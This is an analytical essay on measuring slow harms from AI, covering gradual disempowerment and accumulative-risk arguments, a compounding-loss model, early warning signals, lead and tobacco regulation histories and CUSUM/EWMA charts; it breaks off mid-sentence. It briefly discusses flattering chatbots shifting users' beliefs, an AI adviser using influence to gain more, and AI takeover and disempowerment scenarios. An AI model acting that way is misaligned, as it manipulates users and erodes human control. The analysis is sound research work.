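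Checking replies one at a time could miss a slow change in someone's beliefs. Suppose someone is 50% sure that a colleague is hostile, and each reply multiplies the odds by 1.1. No single reply raises their confidence by more than 2.4 percentage points, but after 30 replies it is about 95%. If replies of the same strength pushed up or down at random, their confidence would usually end up between 37% and 63%. Each push is equally small in both cases. The danger comes from the pushes all going the same way, which a reviewer can see only by looking at the history.

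Real people also talk to friends and change their minds, so the effect may not build up like this. Li and colleagues present their argument as a reason to investigate, and the experiments they cite had mixed results. In one, three weeks with a flattering AI made people less satisfied with their dealings with other people. In another, four-week experiment, the type of chatbot and conversation that researchers assigned had no significant effect on the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have been struggling already.

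Sharma and colleagues looked at whole conversations, which is an improvement on checking single replies. In most of the conversations they flagged for distorting reality, the problem grew as the conversation went on. But they did not follow people from one conversation to the next, so they could not tell whether the severe cases, 0.076% of conversations, were spread evenly or came from a small group who have them constantly. If they were spread evenly, more than half of the people who had three conversations a day would encounter one within a year. The two situations call for different responses.

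Following individuals would solve that problem, but it would require keeping a long record of their private worries. Li and colleagues warn that safety must not become a justification for unlimited surveillance. Studying volunteers who share their histories would be a better start, though people in serious trouble may be less likely to volunteer.

### Late starts, changed definitions and mixed causes

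Many data series begin after the change people want to measure. Sharma and colleagues' trend starts almost two years after ChatGPT's release, and they had to use rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. The research papers are an exception because libraries and databases had kept the old texts, so researchers in 2026 could still measure how people wrote in 2018. An organisation can likewise keep samples of its staff's unassisted work and mark them years later for a skill nobody had thought to test.

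Definitions and methods also change partway through a long-running survey. The General Social Survey used mainly face-to-face interviews until 2018, and NORC moved it mostly online in 2021 because of COVID-19. People may answer differently on a web form than they would to an interviewer, so Pew leaves the 2021 results out of its trend. From 2022 the survey combined interviews with web forms. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* describes separate weights for the two groups of respondents, which should make it easier to compare results collected in similar ways.

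The skill index could have the same problem. If the organisation moved its test online after five years and the new format added 5 points to every score, a 10-point loss over the decade would look like a 5-point loss. Running both versions side by side for four quarters would help the organisation estimate the jump. With 2 points of independent noise in each reading, the average gap between the versions would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, small enough to reveal most of the 5-point jump.

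The hardest fault to fix is that a trend can have several causes. Silver and colleagues list the internet, political polarisation, inequality, the decline of religion and more time spent alone as possible reasons for falling trust, but do not claim that any of them caused it. Many of these changes happened over the same decades, so we cannot separate their effects using a single national trend.

Comparing places that adopted AI at different times would help measure its effect on trust, as the same comparison between teams would in a study of skills. But people who never use AI still read AI-generated text and deal with people who rely on AI. If this exposure lowers their trust too, the comparison will understate AI's effect.

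## Whether small losses compound or get corrected

Small yearly declines in skill, trust and human control would not necessarily add up to a catastrophe. People might notice the damage and repair it, as governments eventually did, in part, with leaded gasoline and tobacco. But each loss might cause further losses or leave people less able to respond. Researchers who disagree about where slow harms from AI will lead mostly disagree about whether repair or compounding will be stronger.

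### From many harms to one collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The decisive route is a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

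Her example is set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and mass surveillance is routine. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Unstable markets crash, people who already distrust each other riot, and governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response.

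This argument has four premises: various AI systems cause local harms, the harms spread between parts of society, they make each other worse, and society becomes less able to correct itself as they build up. The fourth matters most, because without it the blackout is a terrible disaster that people eventually repair. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread quickly, but societies also recovered from it.

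### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without a triggering shock. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP. If AI replaced most human labour, institutions would have less reason to keep people content, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

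| Step in the argument | Premise it needs |
|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Votes, laws and goodwill would not be enough without this dependence |
| AI replaces most human labour and decision-making | AI can do nearly all of it better or more cheaply, and competitors overtake anyone who holds back |
| Institutions drift away from what people want | Nothing else, such as owning shares in AI companies, gives people equivalent influence |
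| The drift spreads between the economy, culture and the state | Power in one can buy power in another, and none stays healthy enough to restrain the rest |
| People cannot reverse it | They notice too late, or have lost the means to act |

For the first step, Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue and tend to depend less on their citizens. This is real evidence, but Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive at least some drop in how much a government depends on its citizens. Norway's government still needs its citizens' work, though, and there is no example yet of a country whose government hardly needs it.

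The fourth step addresses the objection that a healthy state could fix an unhealthy economy. If a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them for taxes, so keeping the state responsive to them would matter even more. For the last step, Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI-run police and surveillance could stop protests before they put pressure on a government.

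*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion while assuming that AI acts in humanity's best interests. Once AI makes better decisions than people do, deciding for oneself stops making sense, and people lose the ability through disuse. Krook also has to assume that no benefit can make up for lost autonomy. Someone who would accept making fewer decisions in exchange for good health and security could agree with his forecast without calling it a catastrophe.

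### Backlash and other brakes

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call harms of this kind extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They note that Kasirzadeh's account still relies heavily on attackers, whereas they worry about companies and governments using AI to pursue their ordinary interests. They also admit that correction does not always work. When a car fails, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. It is much harder to prove that a social media feed caused a particular harm, and regulators have been slow to act. Most of these slow harms resemble the social media case.

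In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both gradual scenarios include reinforcing feedback, in which harm leads to more harm, but leave out balancing feedback, in which harm provokes a response that reduces it. He expects people who lose jobs or freedom to organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811–12 and farm workers did in the 1830s. He also expects countries with different laws and histories to diverge, which makes a uniform global decline less likely. He thinks the response could even come before the most advanced AI does. He calls this a "social singularity", a break in social life that people cause in anticipation of such AI and that is large enough to redirect its development.

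The criticism is a little too sweeping. Kasirzadeh includes temporary recoveries in the diagram and asks in a footnote how to tell when balancing feedback can no longer contain the damage. Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider revolt. But neither paper examines how organised opposition might change the outcome, which is a serious gap in a forecast about billions of people losing influence.

But opposition does not guarantee correction. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that past recoveries may reflect survivorship bias. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out. Timing may decide whether resistance works, since a strike pressures an employer only while the employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues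 are right about the first step, people's power to resist will be greatest before most of them feel much harm.

### A small model

The disagreement can be put into a few numbers. In the organisation with the skill index, let L be the points of unassisted skill that staff have lost since the first test. Each year disuse adds a points to the loss, and retraining removes a fraction b of whatever loss the managers notice:

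next year's loss = L + a − b × (L − loss the managers regard as normal)

Managers who compare today's index with the first test regard zero loss as normal, but if their baseline is only five years old, they regard the loss that already existed five years ago as normal. People's baseline for the weather seems to be roughly that old.

If a is 1 point and b is 0.2, the loss with the first test as the baseline levels off at a ÷ b, or 5 points, because retraining then restores as much each year as disuse removes. With the moving baseline, the managers come to notice a steady 2.5 points, so retraining restores only half a point a year and the loss keeps growing by the other half point.

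So far the losses only add up. They compound if we assume that less skilled staff also train newcomers less well, which adds a further c × L each year, with c = 0.05.

| Baseline | Do losses compound? | Loss after 10 years | Loss after 50 years | Loss noticed in year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | No | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Five years ago | No | 5.8 | 25.8 | 2.5 |
| First test | Yes | 5.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
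| Five years ago | Yes | 6.8 | 55 | 9 |

If the baseline is the first test, even compounding losses level off as long as b is greater than c. If the baseline moves, any compounding eventually makes the loss grow without limit, and more retraining only slows that growth. After ten years, the most stable case and the runaway case are only 2.3 points apart, which is close to the ordinary noise in a single reading, so a decade of results could easily leave both sides convinced they were right.

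Kulveit and colleagues argue that b shrinks as people lose influence, so a fixed baseline would not be enough. If b fell below 0.05, the loss would keep growing even though the managers could see it. Correction can therefore fail without a shifting baseline, and better records would not help people who can see the harm but have no power to stop it. Jedlička, by contrast, expects b to rise as people get angry.

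*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) contains a more formal model of one person and an AI adviser. At each step the person either follows the adviser's directions or acts as they would have anyway, and reliance on the adviser grows with use and fades with disuse. The adviser can therefore use the influence it has to gain more. The model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. People commonly stay in control this way, so the model may exaggerate the danger for those who do.

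### Slower recovery as a warning sign

As correction weakens, a temporary setback should take longer to fade. In the compounding case with the first test as baseline, half of a one-off dip in skill disappears in about four years. If b fell from 0.2 to 0.08, that would take about 23 years, and if b fell to 0.05, the dip would never fade. Researchers call this slower recovery near a tipping point "critical slowing down". Because disturbances last longer and pile up, each reading becomes more like the one before it (rising autocorrelation), and the readings spread out more (rising variance). In principle, a researcher could find both signs in ordinary records without knowing what caused the change.

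The method has had some successes. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, report that autocorrelation rose before major climate shifts in the distant past. But they warn that a system can also tip because of a chance disturbance, an outside shock or a change too fast for it to follow, and these need not produce the signal. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, for instance, the data might show the years of weakening but would not show the cyberattack coming.

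Early warning signals have performed poorly in lakes. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined plankton records from nine lakes and found that most indicators did no better than chance. The best general method classified 71% of yearly records correctly, with an uncertainty range of 47% to 87%. One version of a machine-learning model detected 92% of approaching tipping points in monthly data, but raised a false alarm for 80% of the records with no tipping point ahead. If one lake in ten were approaching a tipping point, only about 11% of that model's alarms would be correct. Many of the sudden changes in the lakes did not appear to involve the kind of tipping point these methods assume.

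A test on honeybees had similar results. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compared five mite-infested hives that collapsed with five treated hives that survived. Variance and autocorrelation, the usual warning signs, often rose in both groups. In a random pair of one collapsing and one surviving hive, the collapsing hive had the stronger warning 32% to 53% of the time, depending on the indicator and how often the sensors recorded. Guessing would give 50%. A falling average temperature did slightly better, at 57% to 66%. Ten hives are too few for precise estimates, but in simulations the usual signs also took about 1,600 days of data to become statistically significant, which is far too long for a beekeeper.

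Other misses include the one reported in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019). The successes may also look better than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) shows that systems that collapsed purely by chance can display the same patterns, so studying only known collapses produces too many apparent warnings. Linked systems are even harder to predict. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) describes cases in which the first system to tip shows warning signs but the one it drags down does not, which is worrying if the danger is that one institution's failure will spread to others.

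Critical slowing down is therefore not a reliable warning of social collapse. Data on trust or human control are usually yearly at best, and the records are far shorter than the lake records in which it failed to give warning. Comparing an indicator's level with a fixed baseline is probably a better guide.

### Evidence that could settle it

It may take decades for trends alone to show which of the two views is right, so testing correction directly makes more sense. The organisation could give a few teams the same refresher course every two years and measure how much skill they regain. If the course restored less skill each time, correction would be weakening, regardless of the trend in the overall index.

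For society as a whole, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's and AI's shares of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how far democratic processes still influence outcomes. A fall in labour's share would not settle the argument, because their critics could still expect voters to stay in charge. It would support Kulveit and colleagues if the places where labour's share fell furthest later became less responsive to their citizens. Evidence for Jedlička would be workers winning limits on AI that lasted after employers had stopped needing those workers. Hollywood's writers, who went on strike partly over AI in 2023, will be a good test once studios can do without them.

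Narayanan and Kapoor's view depends more on how fast AI is adopted. They wrote in 2025 that they had not seen rapid adoption in consequential tasks. But they conceded that regulators might act too late if adoption sped up, and said the adoption rate was key to track. Some uses have spread very fast, including AI-assisted writing in biomedical papers, though polishing an abstract is less consequential than choosing a patient's treatment.

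AI has kept improving quickly in 2026, so it is less safe to assume that its harms will be slow. Faster harm is easier to notice. If the organisation's staff lost 5 points a year through disuse instead of 1, managers with the moving baseline would eventually notice a loss of 12.5 points instead of 2.5, even without compounding. But after ten years the staff would have lost 29 points instead of 6. Statistical warnings also come later relative to the danger when change is faster. In a laboratory experiment on sound vibrations driven by heat, *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) found that the faster the researchers changed the conditions, the less warning time they had.

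Fast progress does not refute Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because by "gradual" they mean without a sudden AI takeover, and the process need not take decades. Speed might even help Jedlička's side, because millions of people who lost their jobs within a few years would be angry at the same time, while employers and governments still depended on many other workers. If the losses were spread over thirty years, each group might protest alone, after the institutions it opposed had stopped needing it.

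## How leaded gasoline and tobacco came to be regulated

People who expect society to repair the slow harms of AI can cite leaded gasoline and cigarettes as precedents. Both did damage for decades, mostly to people who felt nothing at the time, and rich industries defended them. Yet the United States no longer allows leaded fuel in ordinary cars, and the share of American adults who smoke has fallen by about three-quarters since 1965. Luck played a part in both corrections, so it matters how they happened.

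### Five deaths and a nine-month halt

In 1922 General Motors researchers found that adding tetraethyl lead to gasoline stopped engine "knock", which allowed more powerful cars. That October, according to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger along busy roads. A director at the service opposed an investigation because he thought it might take a year and that ordinary use of the fuel would show whether it was dangerous.

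Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923. In October 1924, at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that processed the lead additive, five of the 49 workers died and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations or similar symptoms. Newspapers wrote about "looney gas", and New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned sales. The Surgeon General held a conference in May 1925, and at the end of it the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, suspended production for just over nine months.

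At the conference, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that conditions "would grow worse so gradually" that leaded gasoline would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. Others looked for sudden harm and found none. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also quietly consulting for Ethyl, argued that if the fuel were dangerous, 27 months of sales should have produced some poisonings. The president of the American Public Health Association saw nothing in city statistics to justify a ban. But the statistics would have looked the same if lead had been building up slowly, just as the 8-point alarm usually does not go off while skill declines.

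A committee of scientists then studied 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and reported after seven months that there were "no good grounds" for banning leaded gasoline. It also warned that wider use might eventually cause chronic disease, and urged Congress to pay for further research. Nobody set a date to review the question again, although Congress later set such dates for air-quality standards. The Ethyl Corporation ran the follow-up studies itself.

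### Typical and natural lead

Robert Kehoe, the physician who led that research, found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. Critics objected that other lead in the factory had contaminated these men, so Kehoe tested people in a village outside Mexico City and found lead in them too. But the villagers ate from dishes that contained lead, as Needleman (1998) points out in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, so Kehoe had mistaken a second contaminated group for evidence that lead occurs naturally in the body.

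Kehoe (1960), in *The Metabolism of Lead in Man in Health and Disease*, maintained that lead was harmless below about 80 micrograms per 100 grams of blood. He set this threshold by noting which workers developed recognisable lead poisoning. A worker whose thinking had slowed slightly would not have counted as a case, so Kehoe could not have detected that kind of harm from his data.

The geochemist Clair Patterson was measuring lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth, but industrial lead kept contaminating his samples, so he built a laboratory clean enough to keep it out. In 1965 he published a paper that distinguished typical lead levels, which people have now, from natural levels, which they had before human activity spread lead through their surroundings. Kehoe had conflated the two by using the word "normal."

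Nobody had blood from an uncontaminated person, so Patterson inferred the natural level of lead from other metals, as he explains in *Lead Pollution*. Soil contains about 2,000 times as much calcium as lead. Living things take up calcium and tend to keep out heavier metals, and Patterson used their exclusion of barium to estimate how well they would exclude lead. He estimated that uncontaminated mammals contain about 500,000 times as much calcium as lead. An adult body contains roughly a kilogram of calcium, which implies about 2 milligrams of lead. Americans in the 1960s typically had 200 to 400 milligrams.

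The same blood test result could therefore look reassuring or alarming, depending on the baseline. An average American had about 0.25 parts per million of lead in the blood, less than a third of the 0.8 that doctors associated with lead poisoning but at least 25 times Patterson's estimate of the natural level. His estimate may have been too high, since *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* gives a pre-industrial figure roughly sixty times lower.

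Patterson and his colleagues also measured lead in old layers of Greenland snow. Lead levels were already 25 times the natural level by the start of the Industrial Revolution, and about 500 times by the 1960s. A scientist who took 1750 as the baseline would have found a 20-fold increase and missed the earlier 25-fold one, much as Pauly's fisheries scientists missed the fish that had disappeared before their careers began.

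None of this proved that typical lead levels hurt anyone. Caltech's *Lead*, a 1965 summary of Patterson's work, reported that subtler damage to the nervous system "might occur". According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, convincing evidence that fairly low exposures reduced IQ did not appear until 1979. In 1965 a careful reader could have accepted Patterson's baseline and still doubted that typical levels were harmful, just as a ten-point fall in the skill index doesn't show that an organisation is worse off.

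Kehoe reviewed Patterson's manuscript and recommended publishing it so that everyone could see its faults. The American Petroleum Institute stopped funding Patterson's research. At a 1966 Senate hearing, Kehoe testified that lead in Cincinnati's air had decreased, but Needleman notes that the earlier samples came more often from industrial sites, which alone could explain the decrease. When the National Academy of Sciences set up a panel on airborne lead, it left Patterson out and gave industry scientists sections to write. In 1972, the panel reported that it had found no convincing evidence that low levels were toxic. Needleman was a leading figure on the other side of this fight, so his account is not neutral, but the hearing transcripts and Kehoe's letters support much of it.

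### Converters, teeth and blood

The rule that did most to remove lead from American gasoline was meant to protect catalytic converters, which lead destroys. Carmakers were about to fit them to new cars to reduce other pollutants, so in January 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required unleaded fuel to be generally available by July 1974. In November 1973, the agency issued a separate rule limiting lead in all gasoline to protect health, at a cost that EPA (1973) put at less than a tenth of a cent per gallon. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the health rule by five votes to four, accepting that the agency could act on a significant risk without proving that harm had already happened.

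The EPA then postponed the health limits until 1979. Meanwhile, drivers were replacing old cars with ones that could not use leaded fuel. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) attributes the eventual removal of lead largely to this turnover, which would have removed it in time anyway, and credits the health evidence with making the removal happen sooner.

The most influential health evidence came from baby teeth, which store lead for years, whereas blood mostly reflects recent exposure. In *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979), Needleman and colleagues compared 58 children with high levels of lead in their teeth to 100 with low levels. The high-lead group scored about four points lower on an IQ test, and none of the 39 other variables the researchers checked could explain the gap. Teachers also rated the two groups' classroom behaviour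 quite differently, according to The Pump Handle. None of the children had obvious lead poisoning. Its symptoms typically become visible at about 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, according to *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children*.

One study of 158 children could not rule out every difference between the families, but studies elsewhere found similar results. A national health survey happened to be taking blood samples between 1976 and 1980. Cry Wolf Project (1983), summarising an analysis by Joseph Annest and colleagues, reports that average blood lead fell 37% while lead in gasoline fell by half. The two declines could have coincided by chance, but blood lead also fell in Shanghai after the city began phasing out leaded gasoline in 1997. The share of children with blood lead above 10 micrograms per decilitre dropped from 57.8% to 25.7% in a year, according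 to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*.

The Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead in gasoline in the early 1980s. Makers of lead additives argued that the rules were unnecessary because leaded fuel was disappearing anyway. Health officials and environmental groups objected. Several large refiners also objected, because they had already paid for equipment to make gasoline with less lead and wanted the government to stop exempting their smaller competitors. The EPA tightened the limits instead. In 1985 it announced a cut from 1.10 grams per gallon to 0.10, effective January 1986, and called lead "still a major public health problem" (EPA 1985). Leaded fuel for road vehicles became illegal in 1996, although aircraft could keep using it (EPA 1996).

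Other countries took longer. When the UN Environment Programme began its campaign in 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol. The last was Algeria, where service stations stopped selling it in July 2021. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) cites an estimate that the bans prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

*Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate that leaded gasoline lowered the combined IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points. Across some 320 million people, that averages 2.6 points each, which is too little for a parent or teacher to notice. But if everyone lost that amount, the share of people scoring below 70 would rise by nearly half, from about 2.3% to 3.4%.

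American officials now flag children with more than 3.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, a threshold set in 2021 to identify the 2.5% of young children with the highest levels. The threshold has fallen as children's exposure has fallen. But because it is based on a percentile, it would also rise if exposure rose, so on its own it would be a poor way to detect such a rise.

### Cigarettes and lung cancer

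With tobacco, researchers could count the harm before they agreed on its cause. Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis could explain part of the increase, and the proposed causes included car exhaust and dust from tarred roads as well as smoking.

In 1950 the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a case-control study, which compares people who have a disease with similar people who don't. Of 649 men with lung cancer in London hospitals, 2 had never smoked, compared with 27 of 649 men with other illnesses. The odds of having smoked were about 14 times as high among the lung cancer patients ((647 × 27) ÷ (2 × 622)). Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham reported similar findings in the United States the same year.

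The average American adult nonetheless smoked more over the following decade, until smoking peaked in 1963. In January 1964 a committee appointed by the Surgeon General, Luther Terry, concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Terry had let the tobacco industry veto nominees and had picked people who had taken no public position, so the companies could hardly call the committee biased. The academy's panel on lead, by contrast, had excluded the best-known critic and included the industry's own staff.

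Warning labels followed in 1966, and a ban on cigarette advertising on American television and radio took effect in 1971. The share of adults who smoked fell from 42% in 1965 to under 12% in 2022, and seems to have fallen a little further since. Higher taxes and bans on smoking indoors also contributed, so the 1964 report was not responsible for the whole decline. Lung cancer deaths took much longer to fall. The death rate among American men did not peak until about 1990, so a government that judged its policy by deaths alone would have thought for decades that it was failing.

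### Manufactured doubt

Manufactured doubt is an effort to make a question look less settled than the evidence shows, usually by paying for research and publicity. In December 1953, the heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. The next month they published a "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers, disputing the evidence that smoking was harmful and promising to fund their own research. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo.

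The lead industry had used a similar approach since the 1920s. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, describes Kehoe's rule that only hard facts about harm should count, not conjecture. For about forty years the industry, which sponsored Kehoe, paid for almost all research on lead's health effects and had little reason to look for most of the facts he asked for.

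Some doubts about smoking were worth answering, even when they came from people with a financial interest. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers, suggested that a gene might make people both want to smoke and develop lung cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out what that would require. Suppose smoking is harmless, the gene multiplies the risk of cancer by R, and it occurs in a fraction p of smokers and q of non-smokers. Then:

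smokers' risk ÷ non-smokers' risk = (1 + p(R − 1)) ÷ (1 + q(R − 1))

Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. Cornfield showed that if a gene explained this whole difference, as Fisher suggested it might, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, however much it raised the risk. If 5% of non-smokers had it, at least 45% of smokers would need it. Nobody had found such a gene. Cornfield's reply shows one way to distinguish Fisher's doubt from that of the tobacco companies. Fisher made a claim that evidence could count against, while the companies could call for more research whatever the results.

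Leaks and lawsuits eventually revealed what the tobacco companies had known. In April 1994 the heads of seven companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Weeks later, leaked papers showed that Brown & Williamson's top lawyer had called nicotine "an addictive drug" in 1963. Minnesota's lawsuit forced the industry to open millions of pages of records to the public in 1998. The same year, the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and accept limits on their marketing. Scientists had known for decades that smoking kills, but the documents made it much harder for the companies to argue that they had doubted it in good faith.

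### Correction, decades late

These histories give some reason to hope that people can reverse a slow harm even when it is profitable, popular and present almost everywhere. According to Needleman, the average blood lead of American children fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 by the late 1990s. No dramatic disaster forced the change. The one obvious disaster, in 1924, led only to safer factories and a short pause in sales.

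Henderson described the problem with leaded gasoline 71 years before the American ban, and most of the exposure came after he had been proved right about how it would spread. Theodore Holford and colleagues estimated in 2014 that tobacco control had prevented 8 million premature deaths in the United States since 1964, while smoking had caused 17.7 million. By that estimate, tobacco control saved fewer than a third of the people smoking would otherwise have killed early. Tobacco still kills more than 7 million people a year worldwide.

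The histories of leaded gasoline and tobacco are encouraging for someone who fears that the harms of AI will end in permanent collapse, because both were eventually regulated. But neither poison stopped people from voting, suing or doing research, so these cases are weak evidence about harms that would weaken those abilities. They are also alarming for someone who wants to know how much damage people will tolerate before acting.

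### Harms that leave no history

Lead and tobacco are also famous because people noticed them. A slow harm that nobody noticed leaves no hearings or leaked memos for historians to study. Suppose twenty slow harms began in the last century, and people noticed eight and corrected six of those. A historian who counted only the noticed harms would find that 75% were corrected, when the true rate was 30%.

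Famous cases probably overstate how often people correct slow harms, and the same selection may make correction look slower than it usually is. People remember long fights against stubborn industries, but they rarely hear about a company that quietly drops an ingredient after two years because of a bad test result.

Patterson's work suggests a way to find some of the missing cases. He found lead where nobody was looking for a problem, because old snow had preserved an accidental record of it. Researchers could pick stored blood samples or old exam papers at random and look for changes that nobody has complained about. This would still miss harms that leave no physical trace.

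### Would skill or trust meet the same conditions?

Several things helped with lead or tobacco, and a loss of skill or trust caused by AI would have only some of them.

| What helped | Leaded gasoline | Cigarettes | Unassisted skill | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A baseline free of exposure | Inferred from geochemistry, then old snow | Non-smokers and early death records | Old test scores, and people who do not use AI | Surveys from before ChatGPT |
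| A measure of exposure | Lead in blood and teeth | People knew how much they smoked | Usage logs | Poor, since people often cannot tell what AI wrote |
| An outcome to count | IQ scores, but only from the 1970s | Deaths from lung cancer | Tests without the tool | Survey answers that are hard to interpret |
| A separate reason to act | Catalytic converters | States wanted to recover medical costs | Exams that prevent cheating, and backups for outages | Fraud prevention |

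Loss of skill can be measured fairly well compared with these harms, provided somebody runs the tests, but the effect may be too small to be conclusive. Cornfield could dismiss a hidden cause of lung cancer because it would have had to be nine times as common in smokers as in nonsmokers. In the Polish colonoscopy study, the detection rate before AI was only 1.27 times the later unassisted rate, so a modest difference between the two groups of patients might explain the fall. An AI company could dispute a result like that without manufacturing doubt, because the result is already uncertain. Lead's effect on IQ was also small, and it took many studies in different places to establish it.

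Trust is a harder case because nothing measures it as directly as a blood test measures lead. The best hope may be a policy adopted for another reason, as catalytic converters were. If banks and phone companies verify callers to reduce fraud, people might also become less suspicious of each other, whether or not anyone ever proves that AI had made them more suspicious.

The harm from cigarettes was also easier to detect than the harm from leaded gasoline, because researchers could compare smokers with the millions of people who did not smoke. By the time Kehoe looked for people without lead in their bodies, he could not find any. Suppose the organisation with the skill index had never tested its staff until year ten, when their true skill was 90. If it then checked whether that was normal by testing staff at other firms that had used the same tool for as long, they would also score about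 90, and the managers would conclude, as Kehoe did, that nothing was wrong. People who have hardly used AI can still provide a better comparison, but only if someone tests them while there are enough of them left.

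## Statistical charts that detect slow drift

An organisation that kept test results from before its staff used AI still has to decide when a lower score is more than noise. Factories had the same problem long before AI, because a machine that slowly wears out makes parts that each look acceptable. Engineers and statisticians developed charts for them that can detect a small, lasting change much sooner than an alarm for sudden drops, but only if the baseline stays fixed.

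### Judging one reading at a time

In the 1920s the American engineer Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart. Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues explain in *Bristol, Shipman, and clinical governance* that the chart separates common-cause variation, the ordinary scatter of a stable process, from special-cause variation, which has a particular source worth looking for. The user draws limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the normal level, and investigates any reading outside them.

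If the readings are independent and normally distributed, a stable process produces one outside the limits 0.27% of the time, so a false alarm occurs on average about once every 370 readings (1 ÷ 0.0027). The mean number of readings until the chart signals is called its average run length. A good chart has a long average run length while the process is stable and a short one once the process has shifted.

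If the level falls by one standard deviation and stays there, the lower limit is two standard deviations away instead of three. About 2.3% of readings then fall below it, so the average wait for an alarm is 44 readings, or 11 years of quarterly tests. The chart is slow because it tests each reading separately. One reading a standard deviation below normal is unremarkable, but ten in a row would be very unlikely if nothing had changed.

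*Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* compares two ways of checking the records of 3,983 heart surgery patients. The researchers found no significant variation in deaths between calendar years, after allowing for how ill the patients were, but a chart that added up the results continuously crossed its 99% limits twice.

### Adding up small departures

The British statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954. To look for a fall, the user first converts each reading into z(t), the number of standard deviations it is below a fixed baseline. On the skill index, where the baseline is 100 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, a reading of 97 has a z of 1.5.

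Let δ be the size of fall the user wants to detect, also in standard deviations. From the formula for the normal curve, a reading is e^(δz − δ²/2) times as likely if the level has fallen by δ as if it has not. Ratios for independent readings multiply, so their logarithms add, and each reading contributes:

δz − δ²/2 = δ × (z − δ/2)

A reading is therefore evidence of a fall only if z is more than half of δ. Calling that half k, and dropping the constant multiplier, gives the CUSUM:

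S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k)

S starts at zero and is never allowed to go below it. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, explains that without the floor at zero, years of good results would push S so low that a later decline would take longer to set off the alarm.

A common choice for detecting a fall of one standard deviation is k = 0.5 and h = 5. When S passes 5, the readings since it was last at zero are more than e⁵ (about 148) times as likely under such a fall as under no change. S always counts from the starting point that makes the decline look worst, so the odds of a real fall are not 148 to 1.

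The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart, which S. W. Roberts introduced in 1959, smooths the readings instead. It starts at the baseline, and each new value mixes the latest reading, x(t), with the previous average:

E(t) = λx(t) + (1 − λ)E(t − 1)

If λ is 0.2, the latest reading has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. Averaging cancels some of the noise, so the limits can be closer to the baseline than they are for single readings. If single readings have a standard deviation of σ, adding up the squared weights gives the variance of the average, and the limits are:

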